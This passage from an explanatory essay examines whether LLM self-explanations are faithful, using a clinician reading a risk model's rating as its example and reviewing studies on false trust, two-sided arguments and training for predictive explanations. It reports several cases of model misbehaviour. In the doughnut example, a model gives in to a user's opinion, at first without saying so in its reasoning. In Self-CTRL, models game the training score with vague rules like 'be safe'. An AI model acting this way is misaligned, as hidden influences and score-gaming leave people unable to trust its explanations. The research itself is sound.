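A rerun can fail in other ways. If the clinician alters the heart tracing but the referral letter still describes it as normal, the record contradicts itself, and the model may give a low rating only because it relied on the letter. She therefore has to change everything in the record that reports the same result. Altered inputs can also cause unusual behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. She also needs to work on a separate copy so that invented results never enter the patient's file.

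Tools that read a model's internal activity don't yet offer an easier way to learn how it reasoned. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three such tools and asked it to predict how changes to a prompt would affect Gemma 3 27B. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools often showed both the altered feature and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the feature caused the behaviour.

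### Stating the scope and the accuracy

Most users won't run ten versions of a record, so a product designer has to help them on the screen. The simplest improvement is to state what the explanation covers. Under the model's sentence, the hospital's screen could list the information the model received and add a note saying "This explanation does not show how the rating would change if a result were different." This would bring the text closer to what Peet's ideal speaker would write.

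The hospital's own software can list the inputs the model received, so that list is reliable even when the model's explanation isn't. If it shows that the model never received the kidney tests, the clinician can rule out any interpretation of the explanation in which those tests affected the rating. But if the model lists the factors that *influenced* the rating, that list is another self-explanation, and the more specific it is, the more ways it can be false.

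Scope notes address misreading, but people may not absorb them. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people often read too much into a chart despite a short note, and practice with a chatbot helped much more than the note did. A designer may therefore need to train users as well as inform them.

A designer can also show how often explanations of this kind are accurate. This gives a careful user something safer to believe, though it doesn't correct a false explanation. Instead of believing that the test results counted, she can believe that they *probably* did, because 93 of 100 such explanations were accurate when the hospital checked them. That belief could be true even if this explanation were false.

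She still can't tell which seven explanations are bad. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports that Zhang and colleagues found the same difficulty with confidence scores. The scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. A separate figure for letters that contain a reassuring remark would help, because the explanations are worse for those letters and showing everyone 7% hides the difference.

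### Giving arguments on both sides

An explanation that includes only arguments for the model's answer gives the reader no reason to doubt it. In the same paper, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether giving arguments for and against the answer works better. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 to problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes, and half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

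False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

*false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted)*

| Shown with the problem | Answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 51.0% |
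| Answer and arguments for it | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 46.9% |

Two-sided explanations did well on every measure of judgment. But Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati also conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, and their figures don't support this. False trust was higher in the answer-only group (47.3%) than with any kind of explanation, including two-sided ones (40.9%). In a footnote they suggest, plausibly, that the answer-only participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones.

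Their warning fits the last column better, but only for one-sided arguments, which raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 54.2% to 58.0%. Summaries lowered it to 51.0%. They also raised the share of right answers accepted from 60.4% to 66.0%, so they improved both rates, contrary to the paper's claim that only two-sided explanations did. All these differences are uncertain because each group made only about 200 judgments. The gap between 53.8% and 60.4%, for example, is about 13 judgments, which could be due to chance.

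Expertise may matter too. People who said they couldn't solve a problem judged correctly 56.7% of the time with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with the answer alone. People who said they knew the answer immediately did better with the answer alone (80.0%) than with two-sided explanations (61.5%). These subgroups are small. The clinician resembles both, since she can judge the patient's risk but not the model's reasons.

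Participants judged whether the AI's answer was correct, but someone can rightly reject an answer while being wrong about how the model reached it. Only one question was about the model's reasoning. It asked participants whether the text had *helped* them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of R1's chains of thought, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments from the problem and the answer alone.

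Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly propose that a medical model give a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. This too would help her judge the answer. To help the clinician judge whether test results produced the rating, the screen would need to show evidence for and against that claim. The evidence for it might be that the rating rises when the heart tracing is abnormal, and the evidence against it that the model gives most patients of this age a low rating whatever their tests show. If this evidence comes from rerunning the model, it addresses inaccuracy. If the model simply writes both sides, the clinician has two more self-explanations, although the one against the claim may stop her from believing it too readily.

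### Training models to give predictive explanations

Developers can try to make the explanations themselves more accurate by rewarding those that help an observer predict the model's behaviour, which is also what Normalized Simulatability Gain measures. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models in four steps:

1. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and run the model with and without it.
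2. A second model reads the chain of thought from the run with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state how the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to make the prediction come out right.
4. They train the model towards texts that led to correct predictions and away from texts that didn't, then repeat the process.

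A model could pass a careless version of this test by always admitting that the cue influenced it, as Qwen3-8B did in its replies about hints. Hase and Potts therefore use a score that penalizes false admissions. Write h for the share of real influences that the second model detects and f for its rate of false alarms:

*G = √(h × (1 − f))*

If every answer led to an admission, h and f would both be 1 and G would be 0. Training raised G by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. On one set of logic questions, h rose from 12% to 87% while f stayed below 3%.

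In one question, a woman had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user suggested that it was no big deal. Before training, the model agreed, and its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but didn't give it as a reason for the answer. After training, the model argued that she had been inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still gave in to the user, but its reasoning now showed this to the reader.

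If the clinician's model had learned to report reassuring remarks in this way, it would have said so in the close cases where the remark lowered the rating. She wouldn't have formed a false belief about the tests in those cases, so her actual belief would be safe on Sosa's test without any check. But this training changed the chain of thought, which she doesn't see. A developer would have to apply the training to the sentence on her screen and test it there.

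The gains were also narrow. When the altered questions were more varied, with different subjects or reversed wording, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and training on cues didn't transfer to these questions. Training on cues also did little for cues that argue *against* an answer. For Qwen3-235B, G rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A model might therefore learn to report "probably nothing serious" but still omit a note that the heart tracing was unreliable.

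Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer the follow-up question, using the measured effects of thousands of changes to prompts. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said "yes" about moral judgments. Afterward, it recognized 82% of the cases where the hint mattered, with 9% false alarms. Qwen3.5-397B still recognized only 11% after training. Developers can therefore use training to make follow-up questions more useful, but they have to test each model's replies.

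*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own rules. The model stated how it handled a type of request, such as questions about its own identity or emotions, and separately responded to a real request of that type. The training rewarded it when its statement and its response were consistent. To test the stated rules, another model used them to write new requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of these before training and 92% after.

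Pres and colleagues also did the reverse, training the model's behaviour to fit its stated rules. For the clinician, this would mean training the model to base its ratings on test results whenever it says it does. Her belief would be safer, but the ratings might get worse, because such training can discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words.

### Improving the score without improving the explanation

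A developer who rewards predictable behaviour may get it without better explanations. In two of the four sets of varied questions that Hase and Potts used with gpt-oss-120b, the second model's predictions improved because the answers had become easier to predict even without the chain of thought. Hase and Potts found this by also measuring predictions made from the answer alone.

A model can also raise its score by being vague. Without safeguards, the models in *Self-CTRL* often ended up stating the rule "be safe" for every kind of request, which is hard to contradict and useless for predicting what the model will refuse. The clinician's model could learn to write "I rated this patient low risk because of the information in the record". That sentence would be true in nearly every close case, so a belief in what it strictly implies would be safe. But it can be read in even more ways than "the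 relevant test results", and she could easily read more into it, so training against inaccuracy would have made misreading more likely.

Pres and colleagues made the model state what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also had several judges with opposing ethical outlooks score each rule, since a vague rule should divide them more than a precise one. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers. But specific explanations can mislead. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident claims about particular changes were often wrong.

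Training a model to explain its behaviour can also leave the explanations out of date, because the behaviour shifts during training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, then examined cases where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations. When the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original, its explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of these cases, depending on the task. Without that constraint, they fitted the old behaviour better than the new. A hospital that has measured the accuracy of its model's explanations should therefore measure it again after every update.
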